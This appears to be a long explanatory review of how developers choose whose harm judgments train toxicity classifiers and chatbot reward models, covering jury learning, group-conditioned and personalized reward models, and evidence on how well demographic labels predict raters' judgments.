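Gordon and colleagues argue that developers have a responsibility to decide whose judgments their classifiers reflect. A classifier has to give one verdict on a disputed comment, and any verdict matches some raters' judgments and contradicts others'. Training on majority labels leaves the decision to whichever groups were most numerous in the data, often without the developer noticing. Since every classifier has a jury, the people whose judgments it reflects, developers should choose that jury deliberately and publish it.

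The argument supports making the choice explicitly, but not necessarily letting the developer make it, since another body could be just as explicit. Gordon and colleagues partly accept this. In one of their scenarios, the owner of a news-sharing site agrees on a jury with members of its community. The researchers also want companies to publish their jury compositions so that people can object, as a party in an American court can when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds. Otherwise, a developer could deliberately choose jurors who share its prejudices.

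Publishing a jury's composition may not expose that, because the system also lets developers pick individual raters. A developer could choose six Black and six White jurors who all rate leniently, and the published racial composition would look balanced.

A company's own judgment also carries little authority with the public. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans how legitimate they would find various judges of misleading posts if they disagreed with the decision. On a 7-point scale, panels of subject experts averaged 4.2, while the head of the social media company averaged 2.8, about the same as a coin flip did. A jury of three ordinary users averaged about 3.2, but a nationally representative jury of 30 people who had passed a knowledge test and could discuss the case matched the experts.

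The company head's low rating may not fully apply to jury learning, because choosing a jury is different from ruling on posts. But simulated jurors never discuss anything, and users might see jury learning as just another algorithm. Algorithms received an average rating of 3.0. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), the attitude participants expressed most often was that algorithms don't apply beliefs of their own. Publishing a jury's composition would correct that impression, but it might also reduce trust in the system.

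*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes other ways to decide whose feedback counts. Developers could borrow methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which aim to make a small group representative of a population, or people could delegate their say to someone else. Such an assembly could also set the jury's composition. For a commercial product, the developer would probably still have to convene the assembly and decide which population it should represent. But choosing a fair procedure leaves the developer less room to favor its own views than choosing the jury's seats directly. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to deflect blame, so the developer should also remain answerable for the result. These safeguards matter more for a chatbot, because the verdicts become a training signal and the users don't form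 one community that could agree on a jury.

### Which groups get seats, and how many?

Developers can give jury seats only to groups that the dataset records. The toxicity dataset records whether religion is important to a rater, but not which religion, so a developer couldn't give Muslims more seats when a comment insults Islam. Small groups are a problem even when the dataset records them. Non-binary people made up about 1% of the raters, or roughly 170 people, yet the moderators gave them about 30% of the seats. Errors in predicting their judgments would therefore affect many verdicts.

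Gordon and colleagues' interface rejects groups too small to sample from and tells the developer to collect more data. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that collecting more data can burden minorities and threaten their privacy, especially if the resulting system does little for them. Developers could instead allot some jury seats by experience. Kumar and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.64, while regularly seeing others face abuse multiplied them by 0.78. People familiar with abuse therefore aren't always stricter judges of it.

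Whether targets of abuse deserve extra seats depends partly on what the jury is deciding. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labeling, where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labeling, where only some views count. Medical labels call for people with medical training, and lived experience can also be a kind of expertise. But when a community sets its norms, all its members' views matter. Moderation involves both kinds of question. Members of a group may know best whether a remark demeans them, but removing it also affects the person who wrote it and everyone who might have read it.

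Raters do answer the two questions differently. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reanalyzed the same toxicity data, in which raters had also said whether each comment should be removed. Women and Asian raters were more likely than men and White raters to want a given comment removed, even though they didn't see it as more toxic. A developer could therefore give targets extra seats when judging how harmful a comment is, and use an equal vote to decide how much harm justifies removal.

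Chen and Lee also provide the best evidence that allotting seats in proportion to population can leave some groups less protected than others. They simulated pools of 20 moderators in which one randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decided whether to remove it. They then measured how much this lowered the average toxicity that each group perceived. Even when the pool matched the US population, Black raters and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) raters benefited least. LGB raters caught up with others only when they held about 40% of the seats. When a majority of five moderators decided, they needed about 70%, or more than eight seats on a jury of twelve, though that estimate relies on a model to fill in missing judgments.

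Giving one group more seats often leaves other groups worse off. As men's share of the simulated pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity that women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. The measure also leaves out harm to the people whose comments are removed, so it can't show when moderators have removed too much. For a chatbot, the corresponding harm would be needless refusals.

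## Reward models conditioned on a group

To use a jury in training a chatbot, a developer needs to know how each group on the jury would judge a new response. A group-conditioned reward model predicts this. An ordinary reward model is a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y. A group-conditioned reward model is a function r(x, y, g), where g identifies a group of raters. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies within each group:

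P(a rater in g prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A, g) − r(x, B, g)))

Suppose 60% of raters are in a group that picks a joke with a slur over the clean version 80% of the time, and the other 40% are in a group that picks it 10% of the time. The group-conditioned model should score the joke with the slur 1.39 points higher than the clean one for the first group and 2.20 points lower for the second. An ordinary reward model fits only the pooled vote, which is 52 to 48, so it scores the joke with the slur 0.08 points higher.

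A weighted jury then combines the groups' scores. If each group gets half the seats and the developer averages the scores, the slur is 0.41 points behind. The developer can reallocate the seats without retraining the reward model, but would need to retrain the policy.

A personalized reward model conditions on one user, usually the person who will read the response, instead of a group g. This matters for harm because the person who asks for a joke with a slur is often not the person the slur demeans. Jury learning and the demographic-aware model by Xu and colleagues also predict individuals' ratings, but jury learning uses its predictions to fill the seats of a jury rather than to please the reader.

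Developers can condition a reward model on a group by training a separate model for each group, putting the group's name in the input, providing some of the group's past judgments, or inferring a hidden variable from a user's comparisons. They can also combine these methods. For example, *Whose View of Safety?*, a 2025 project on image safety, gave language models a rater group's demographics, with or without examples of human ratings, and asked them for harm scores.

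### A separate model for each group

A reward model trained only on a small group's comparisons has little data to learn from. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a general reward model and trains a copy for each of seven countries, using PRISM comparisons from that country's raters.

Their method first removes most pairs on which the country's raters agree with the general model, since these teach the copy little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

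weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r₊ − r₋) / β)

Here r₊ is the general model's score for the response the rater chose, r₋ is its score for the other response, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected response 1 point higher, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points higher. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each version predicted correctly, averaged over the seven countries, for two general reward models:

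| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The best version beats plain training on the country's data by 1.3 points for OpenAssistant and 0.1 for Tülu 3. These gains are small, and some countries' test results may come from only three or four people, because Oh and colleagues included countries with little more than 20 raters and held out 15% of the raters for testing. Filtering alone does worse than chance, presumably because the copy learns to contradict the general model even where the country's raters agree with it.

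The weighting is a questionable choice for harmlessness. Oh and colleagues reduce the influence of strong disagreements because these are more likely to be errors or extreme preferences. But if a general model gives a high score to a joke that one group finds deeply offensive, the formula gives the group's objection almost no weight. On the test pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the OpenAssistant model, the tuned version matched the raters' preference only 29% of the time, compared with 27% after plain training. Some of those disagreements must be careless ratings, so the model shouldn't match all of them, but a developer would learn little from it about where a group dissents.

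Results are more encouraging when the training data specifically concern a culture's norms. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models on culture-specific judgments of what is appropriate in a given situation. In best-of-n selection, these models chose better responses than general reward models, including much larger ones.

### The group's name as an input

A single model can instead learn from all groups at once, with a label showing which group made each judgment. Elle found that adding a description of a person to the prompt of an ordinary reward model has little effect. The label might work better if it is also included during training.

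Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, tested this on 187 forums on Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They counted a comment as preferred to another if it had at least twice as many upvotes despite being posted later. This gave them about 1.4 million training pairs. They then trained one reward model with the forum's name in front of each question and one without:

| Topic of forums | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name |
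|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The forum name helps by about a point at most. One reason is that a question often reveals which forum it came from, so the forum is only partly a hidden context. Kumar, Park and colleagues found some support for this. The policy they trained with forum names had a smaller advantage on questions where a classifier could easily guess the forum.

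Small gains in a reward model's accuracy don't rule out larger changes in a policy. The researchers trained the policies with DPO, without using the reward models. GPT-4, judging which answer the forum would upvote, preferred the answers of the policy trained with forum names over those of one trained without them in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the topic. When the researchers gave the policy trained with names the name of a random forum on the same topic, its answers won only 41% to 48% of the time against those it wrote with the right name. Human judges also preferred the policy trained with names, 46.5% to 37.1% with the rest ties, but most didn't regularly use the forum they were judging for.

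Upvotes measure what is popular in a forum, which can include cruel remarks. Conditioning on a group's name doesn't help if the group was absent from the training data, unless the model can infer the group's views from the name.

### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) identifies a group by examples of its judgments instead of by name, which lets it handle new groups. GPO trains one small model on many groups. The model can then predict a new group's judgments from a few known ones, with no further training.

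GPO represents each judgment as a pair (e, s), where e is an embedding of the prompt and response together and s is the score the group gave. A language model computes e by averaging the vectors it produces for each token in the text. This reduces a long conversation to a single vector, so many examples fit in GPO's input.

At each training step, GPO picks a group at random and splits its judgments into context and targets. The small model gets the embeddings and scores of the context, but only the embeddings of the targets, and it predicts the missing scores. Training minimizes

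loss = − (sum over targets i of log p(s_i | e_i, context))

averaged over groups and over context sizes. This is the same kind of loss that developers use to fit a Bradley-Terry model, applied to scores that the model has not been given. Because the group keeps changing, the model can't succeed by memorizing one group's opinions. It has to learn how some judgments predict others. If a group rated one joke about immigrants as harmful, for instance, it will probably object to a similar one.

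The small model is a six-layer transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. Transformers normally mark the position of each item in the input because word order affects meaning. But a group's judgments have no natural order, so the prediction shouldn't change if a developer enters the same 15 judgments in a different order.

GPO therefore leaves out the position markers and joins each embedding to its score in a single item, since otherwise nothing would link a score to its response. Target items have a zero in place of the score. Context items can influence one another, but each target's predicted score depends only on that target and the context, so other responses scored at the same time can't change it.

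GPO's predictions matched groups' answers better than a standard transformer's did, with alignment scores of 0.80 to 0.82 against 0.77 to 0.78. Unlike GPO, the standard transformer also predicted the targets one after another, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring order.

### Predicting survey answers

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US groups, using 500 questions from OpinionQA, and on 14 countries, using 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international surveys. They treated each possible answer as a response and scored it by the share of the group that chose it. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest.

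For OpinionQA, the alignment score measures how far people would have to move, on average, along the scale of answers to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If a group splits evenly between the first two and a model predicts that everyone picks the first, half the people must move one step, so the average move is 0.5 steps. The longest possible move is three steps, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. Poor predictions can still score well. GlobalOpinionQA's answers often have no order, so its score uses a different measure of the distance between distributions.

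They compared GPO with these alternatives:

- giving every answer an equal share
- using a language model's own answer probabilities
- describing the group in the prompt
- putting examples of the group's answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning the language model on the group's answers
- training a separate reward model on the group's answers
- fine-tuning the language model across many groups to use examples in its prompt

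The last method was GPO's strongest competitor on the US groups, where GPO's average alignment score was 7.1% higher. On the 14 countries, GPO scored 8.4% higher than the second-best method. Fine-tuning across groups took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO. Examples in the prompt alone made the language model's predictions worse than no examples, perhaps because the format was unfamiliar.

The separate reward models did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. But each was trained on only 15 or 20 examples, so this is weak evidence of how a reward model would do with thousands of comparisons from a group.

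These tests are also easier than a developer's task in two ways. First, the groups overlap. Republicans and conservatives, for example, are largely the same people, so a group that is new to GPO may closely resemble one in its training data. Second, because every group answered largely the same questions, GPO had apparently trained on other groups' answers to the test questions. It only had to predict how the new group differed, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated.

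Adding the group's name to the examples lowered GPO's alignment score from 0.946 to 0.926 when it trained on 80% of the US groups, and by similar amounts in the other splits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small transformer, unlike a language model, has no information about what the names mean. Its training data also included at most 18 group names. This result is therefore weak evidence against using names in a large reward model.

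Above all, these are survey answers, not judgments of harm. Knowing whether people are satisfied with democracy does not reveal which jokes they would find cruel. Zhao and colleagues explain how GPO's scores could guide best-of-n selection or PPO, but they tested neither. Accuracy on a fixed list of answers doesn't show how accurate GPO's scores would remain if a policy learned to exploit their errors.

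Later work moves GPO closer to being used as a reward model. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each group has a GPO-style model that scores a policy's answers to multiple-choice questions. The groups train these models without pooling their data. Oh and colleagues compared GPO with their own method on four countries in GlobalOpinionQA. Their method scored 89.7 out of 100, GPO scored 83.3, and the general reward model scored 83.0. However, they had picked countries where their method did well on PRISM, and GPO still scored higher on Australia.

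### Variational preference learning

A reward model can be conditioned on groups without naming them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents a user's hidden context with a latent variable z, a short list of numbers. The reward model becomes r(x, y, z), and a second network, the encoder, estimates z from several of the user's comparisons. The encoder returns a probability distribution over z, which should be wide when the comparisons reveal little about the user.

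The two networks train together to maximize

average of log P(the user's choice | z) − KL(encoder's distribution for this user, common starting distribution)

The first term rewards values of z that help predict the user's choices. The second is a KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to limit a policy's drift. Here it keeps the encoder from overfitting to a few comparisons. Training requires only a record of which comparisons came from the same person, not demographic information.

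This makes variational preference learning (VPL) mainly a method for personalization. A developer could turn it into a group-conditioned model by estimating z for many members of a group, but the numbers in z have no labels. The developer would still need to know who belongs to a group to give that group seats on a jury.

VPL also leaves the scale of each user's scores undetermined. If a user always prefers short answers, a gap of 5 points between the scores of short and long answers predicts that choice almost as well as a gap of 50. Users with larger gaps would then dominate the training of a shared policy. A jury that averages group scores has the same weakness, since a group with inflated gaps gets more influence than its share of seats warrants. Poddar and colleagues addressed the scale problem in simulated robot tasks by replacing each score with the average predicted probability of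 beating the alternatives. This is a Borda count for a single user, so it puts users on a common scale but again discards how strongly they feel.

For language models, the researchers used simulated users. One dataset had two users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two disagreed, so a reward model that ignored the user could do little better than guess. With the GPT-2 language model, an ordinary reward model was right 50% of the time and VPL 75%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53% and 61%. Real people are less consistent, and most of their judgments aren't simply a choice between helpfulness and honesty.

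The encoder can also fail to separate users. The KL term is smallest when every user gets the same distribution over z, so training may converge to that solution if the reward model can predict most choices without z. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents this collapse in VPL, where z no longer distinguishes users with different preferences.

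### How the methods do with real users

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested GPO and VPL on real people's comparisons. They used PRISM users with at least five comparisons each, and kept pairs on which several language models disagreed. The ranges below cover language models of different sizes:

| Method | Information about the user | Accuracy |
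|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | None | 51.7–54.4% |
| Language model as judge | Demographics | 53.9–55.0% |
| GPO | Past comparisons | 55.3–56.5% |
| VPL | Past comparisons | 58.2–58.3% |
| Ordinary reward model | None | 61.7–64.3% |

The ordinary reward model did best, even though it had no information about the user. It had the advantage of training on the full dataset, while GPO and VPL trained on a filtered part of it, but a developer would normally have the full dataset too. On these data, more comparisons from people in general helped more than a few from the user.

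Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's past judgments are more useful than demographics. Their largest language model, used as a judge, was right 57.8% of the time with examples of the user's past choices and 53.9% with demographics. But their smallest model did better with demographics (55.0%) than with examples (at most 52.2%), possibly because it was too weak to learn much from the examples. These results are for individuals. A group's average judgment is probably easier to predict, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

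### Tests on judgments of harm

Few of these methods have been tried on harm ratings. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that personalized predictions of how harmful people find a prompt are significantly more accurate than predictions of the consensus, but its raters were all in the US and judged prompts rather than chatbot responses. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses the DICES dataset, in which raters judged chatbot responses. The researchers trained models to predict raters' safety verdicts from readable features, such as whether the chatbot asks a follow-up question, and compared these models across demographic groups. Such models can help explain why groups disagree, but the researchers didn't use them to train a chatbot.

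In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of training on a group's harm judgments. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender, some designed to provoke bad behavior. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of each of seven language models on women's toxicity ratings and another on men's. DPO uses no separate reward model, so each group's ratings shaped the policy directly.

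GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on average than those trained on men's, a statistically significant difference. This difference was about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction that training on everyone's ratings produced relative to no training.

That may understate what group conditioning could do for harm, because men and women disagree less about many remarks than a slur's targets disagree with other people. Ali and colleagues did not make the same comparison for race or politics, where they found no significant differences in toxicity ratings. Their test also measured both sets of models by GPT-4o-mini's standard of toxicity. The test shows that the choice of raters changed what the models wrote, but women didn't judge whether the models trained on women's ratings had become less harmful. The test also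 didn't look for changes unrelated to toxicity or emotional awareness, such as the shifts in flattery and agreement that *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found after aligning models with particular groups.

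## How well a group label predicts its members' judgments

Group conditioning assumes that a rater's group is a useful predictor of what the rater finds harmful. That assumption combines three claims: that groups' average judgments differ, that a person's group predicts that person's judgments, and that giving a model a group's name moves its judgments closer to the group's real ones. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

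### Different averages, similar people

Suppose two equally large groups rate a response for harm from 0 to 100. One group averages 45 and the other 55, and the standard deviation within each group is 25. The variance between the groups is 5² = 25 and the variance within them is 25² = 625, so group membership explains 25/650, or about 4%, of the variance in ratings. Guessing each rater's group average instead of 50 for everybody reduces the typical error from 25.5 points to 25.

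A reward model that only has to predict each group's average can still be useful here, because a 10-point gap between groups could change which response scores higher. But the low percentage is a reason not to use the label to predict an individual's judgments, and it means that the two group averages, 45 and 55, leave out most of the disagreement among raters.

A label can be more informative when a remark is about the group itself. In the lynching conversation from DICES, guessing "unsafe" for every Black and White rater would be right for 25 of 48 people (52%). Guessing "unsafe" only for the Black raters would be right for 32 (67%). However, the researchers picked this conversation to illustrate a gap.

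### What raters' traits explain

*PluriHarms* measures how much of the variation in harm ratings comes from the rater and how much from the prompt. A language model wrote versions of the same requests at 11 levels of harm, from benign to clearly harmful. The researchers selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of that range, and had 100 people rate every one, for a total of 15,000 ratings. Raters imagined that an AI assistant had answered each prompt helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children.

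Raters also reported ten demographic traits and answered questionnaires on their values, morals and empathy, which the researchers condensed into three scores. They then fitted regressions to see what predicted the ratings:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their interactions | 6.9% |
| Prompt features | 27.3% |
| Prompt features and rater traits | 30.7% |

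Prompt features include the type of harm, such as crime or harm to children. In an interaction, one trait changes the effect of another. For example, political differences mattered more among people with experience of online toxicity. People who had encountered more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race had no significant effect by itself, but the researchers coded it only as White or not White.

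They reply that the study's design limits what traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. This is a fair point, since a rater's age is the same for all 150 prompts. By itself, age can explain only why that person rates higher or lower overall, not why people rate a request about trafficking above one about circus elephants.

A fairer comparison leaves out the variation between prompts. The researchers used a language model's internal representation of each prompt to estimate that a linear model could explain at most about 39% of the variance from the text. Traits explain about 4% of the remaining 61%, or 11% when their interactions are included. Some of that 61% must come from carelessness or chance, which no trait could predict.

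On the other hand, the figures for traits may be too high. The regression with interactions used 24 predictors that vary only from rater to rater, and there were just 100 raters. With that many raters, 24 random numbers per person would explain about a quarter of the variance in average ratings if the fit were measured on the same people used to estimate it. So the rise from 2.3% to 6.9% could be partly due to chance.

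### How well models predicted each rater

The researchers also tested whether AI models could predict individual ratings on 50 of the prompts. They used ratings of the other 100 prompts to adjust the models, either to the average rater or to one person at a time. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.20 means 20 points out of 100:

| Model | Information from the other 100 prompts | Error, average rater | Error, individual rater |
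|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | None | 0.386 | – |
| WildGuard, yes-or-no verdict | None | 0.403 | – |
| WildGuard, probability | None | 0.364 | – |
| SafetyAnalyst | Fitted weights | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0.263 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Summary of values | 0.260 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ratings | 0.254 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 | Ratings | 0.256 | 0.195 |
| Claude (seven models) | Ratings | 0.250–0.269 | 0.201–0.233 |
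| Qwen3 (four models) | Ratings | 0.257–0.273 | 0.197–0.229 |

WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst, two specialized safety models, did worse than the general ones. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts did worse than random guesses, probably because a score of 0 or 1 is far off for any borderline prompt. Every model that the researchers adjusted in both ways predicted ratings better with the individual's own data. A few figures are less comparable because Claude Opus 4 refused 15% of the requests and the Qwen3 model with the lowest error gave a usable answer only 66% of the time.

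In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated that even the best possible single score for each prompt would be off from individual ratings by 0.206 on average. Newer models are already close to that limit, with GPT-5.4 at 0.228, so further large improvements would require information about the rater. The language model Kimi-K3 reached 0.168 when given a rater's own past ratings. The study did not test group labels.

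Shi and colleagues trained a model whose input is the prompt and ten demographic facts about the rater, but none of the rater's past ratings. A version trained on the raters' actual ratings had an error of 0.164, slightly lower than Kimi-K3's. This is weaker evidence for labels than it first appears, because the same 100 people supplied the training and test ratings, and ten facts are almost certainly enough to tell most of them apart. The model could have learned that a particular combination of age, income, politics and other traits belongs to someone who rates harshly, which would not help it predict the ratings of a new person from the same groups.

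### Labels for people the model hasn't seen

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use labels in this way. They combined five datasets, in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot responses. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

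When the test used new texts but raters seen in training, demographics improved the predictions, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. When the test used new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gains had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, whose demographic description identified them just as an ID number would.

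The test with new raters gave labels a good chance to help, because the training data could include other people's ratings of the same texts. The model could therefore have learned how other members of a rater's group had judged the same text. But Orlikowski and colleagues scored the predictions one person at a time, and a small but real shift in a group's average could have little effect on such a score. They also point out that earlier studies found the strongest group effects where the text concerned the rater's own identity, such as LGBTQ raters judging homophobic posts, and most of the texts in these datasets were not selected for that.

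### Past ratings and values

If a label is weak evidence about a person, the alternative is to ask for more specific information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of information about raters who were new to the model: demographics, some of the rater's past ratings, and a value profile, which is a short description of the rater's values. People could write their own profiles, but in this study a language model inferred them from the raters' past ratings.

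A second language model used this information to predict the rater's other answers. Sorensen and colleagues trained one version of it for each kind of information and one with no information about the rater, then calculated

information gained = average of log(p_with / p_without)

Here p_with and p_without are the probabilities that the two versions give to the answer the rater chose. If knowing something about a rater raises that probability from 50% to 55%, the gain is log(1.1), or about 0.095. If it makes no difference, the gain is zero.

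Past ratings gave the most information about a person's judgments on all four large datasets, which included DICES and the toxicity data behind jury learning. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information. Demographics generally added little, and the gain was mostly not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, where a person's politics predicts their answers to political questions. Group Preference Optimization did well on that survey, so its results probably overstate how much group labels would help predict judgments of harm.

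Value profiles did less well in *PluriHarms*, where they lowered GPT-4.1's error from 0.263 to 0.233, less than half the improvement from the ratings themselves. GPT-4.1 had no training in using profiles, which may explain part of the difference. But a profile is shorter than 100 ratings and easier for a person to read and correct, which may be worth some loss of accuracy.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted raters into clusters. They started with 100 candidate value profiles, chose a few that together best predicted the raters' judgments, and assigned each rater to the one that fit best. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the information in the past ratings, and eight did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. So raters of chatbot safety do seem to fall into a few groups, but demographic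 categories are a poor guide to which group a rater belongs to.

A developer could allocate jury seats by these clusters instead of by demographic group. That would require past ratings from every juror, and the clusters would be harder to explain to the public. People can object that a jury has too few Black members, but they may not know which cluster they belong to.

### Does a model given the label move toward the group?

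A group-conditioned reward model could still work if it predicted the group's judgments as a whole. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether naming a group in the prompt brings language models' ratings closer to those of real members. They had 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate texts from 1 to 5 for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. The human ratings came from three of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined.

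They compared whole distributions because averages can mislead. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies, and both groups had the same average. The men all chose 2 or 3, but the women were split:

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
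| Llama 70B, woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The measure of match is the one Zhao and colleagues used for OpinionQA. It is based on earth mover's distance, the average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is the sum of the differences between the two distributions' shares of ratings at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without a profile, the distance is 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45 steps. The longest possible move is 4 steps, so the match is 1 − 1.45/4, or about 0.64. With the profile, the distance is 1.30 steps and the match is about 0.67. The profile brought the model's ratings slightly closer to the women's, even though the model now put 84% on a rating that only half of the women chose.

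Without profiles, most models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college graduates better than people with only a high school education. The effect of profiles, which should reduce such gaps, depended on how developers had trained the model. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

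Among base models, profiles improved the match for every group. Among instruction-tuned models, they improved it for White raters, men, and people whose education ended at high school or a college degree, but worsened it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match worsened most on offensiveness, falling by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 means ratings were on average 0.3 steps further from those of the group named in the prompt. On politeness, the match did not worsen for any minority group.

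Instruction tuning made the models better at judging text overall, but not at telling groups apart. Without a profile, the tuned versions matched human ratings better than the base models by 0.077. Larger models also matched human ratings better, but size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped.

Base models spread their probability more evenly over the five ratings, which might have exaggerated their gains. To check this, the researchers looked only at whether a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. By that measure, base models gained more from profiles on average, 0.032 instead of 0.014, and instruction-tuned models still gained almost nothing. Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible cause of the uneven results, but it covers many kinds of training, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

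The profiles seem to have triggered stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but a Black rater's profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters gave below-average politeness ratings, but an Asian rater's profile raised the models' ratings.

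But much of the loss depended on where a model started. Models already rated comments as more offensive than people did, so any increase in their ratings made the match worse, even for a group whose ratings were higher. On politeness, models started far too low, so an increase usually improved the match whether or not the group differed from the average. The match therefore reflects both how well a model represents a group and how well it judges the text in general. For Black raters, the profile changed the model's offensiveness ratings in the right direction, but by about 50% too much.

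The human data are also sparse. Each text had about six ratings, so a group's distribution on one text often came from only one or two people. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces this problem, and the researchers checked the main comparisons after matching groups for the number of raters. They tested only prompting. Training on labeled judgments might correct the size of the shifts, but a developer would first need enough judgments from the group to know how large the shifts should be.

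### What lies behind a group's average

Even a correctly measured gap between groups may not reflect a difference in values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a way to look for other causes by fitting a set of simple rules to each rater's verdicts. On DICES, a language model first marks which features a conversation has, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. Each rule is a combination of these features. The fitted model predicts "unsafe" if any of the rater's rules applies and "safe" otherwise.

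The researchers tested the method on simulated raters by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. They then compared real raters' rules with rules fitted to the expert labels in DICES. Some raters had apparently misread the task and called a response unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case.

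Disagreements among raters need different remedies depending on their cause. Developers can fix misreadings by training raters better and unclear instructions by rewriting them, though the new wording may require a choice between values. If misreadings are more common in one group, a group-conditioned reward model will learn them as that group's standard of harm.

The researchers also fitted rules to each demographic group's majority verdict. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials mostly considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The rule that separated the two groups required three features at once, and such a rule may fit only one or two of the 350 conversations. The researchers warn against using these rules to predict an individual's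 judgment. More usefully, they found that most groups had rules that picked out conversations the overall majority had called safe. A developer could review those conversations before deciding whose verdict to train on.

### Whom to recruit and whom to check

Labels remain useful for deciding whom to ask. With a standard deviation of 25 within each group, a developer who recruits 100 people from each of two groups can measure the gap between their averages to within about 7 points. With 10 from each, the margin is about 22 points, too wide to detect a 10-point gap. A general sample may contain only a few people from a small group, so the developer has to recruit that group's members deliberately. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise advise against using demographic prompts in place of recruiting raters from the groups of interest.

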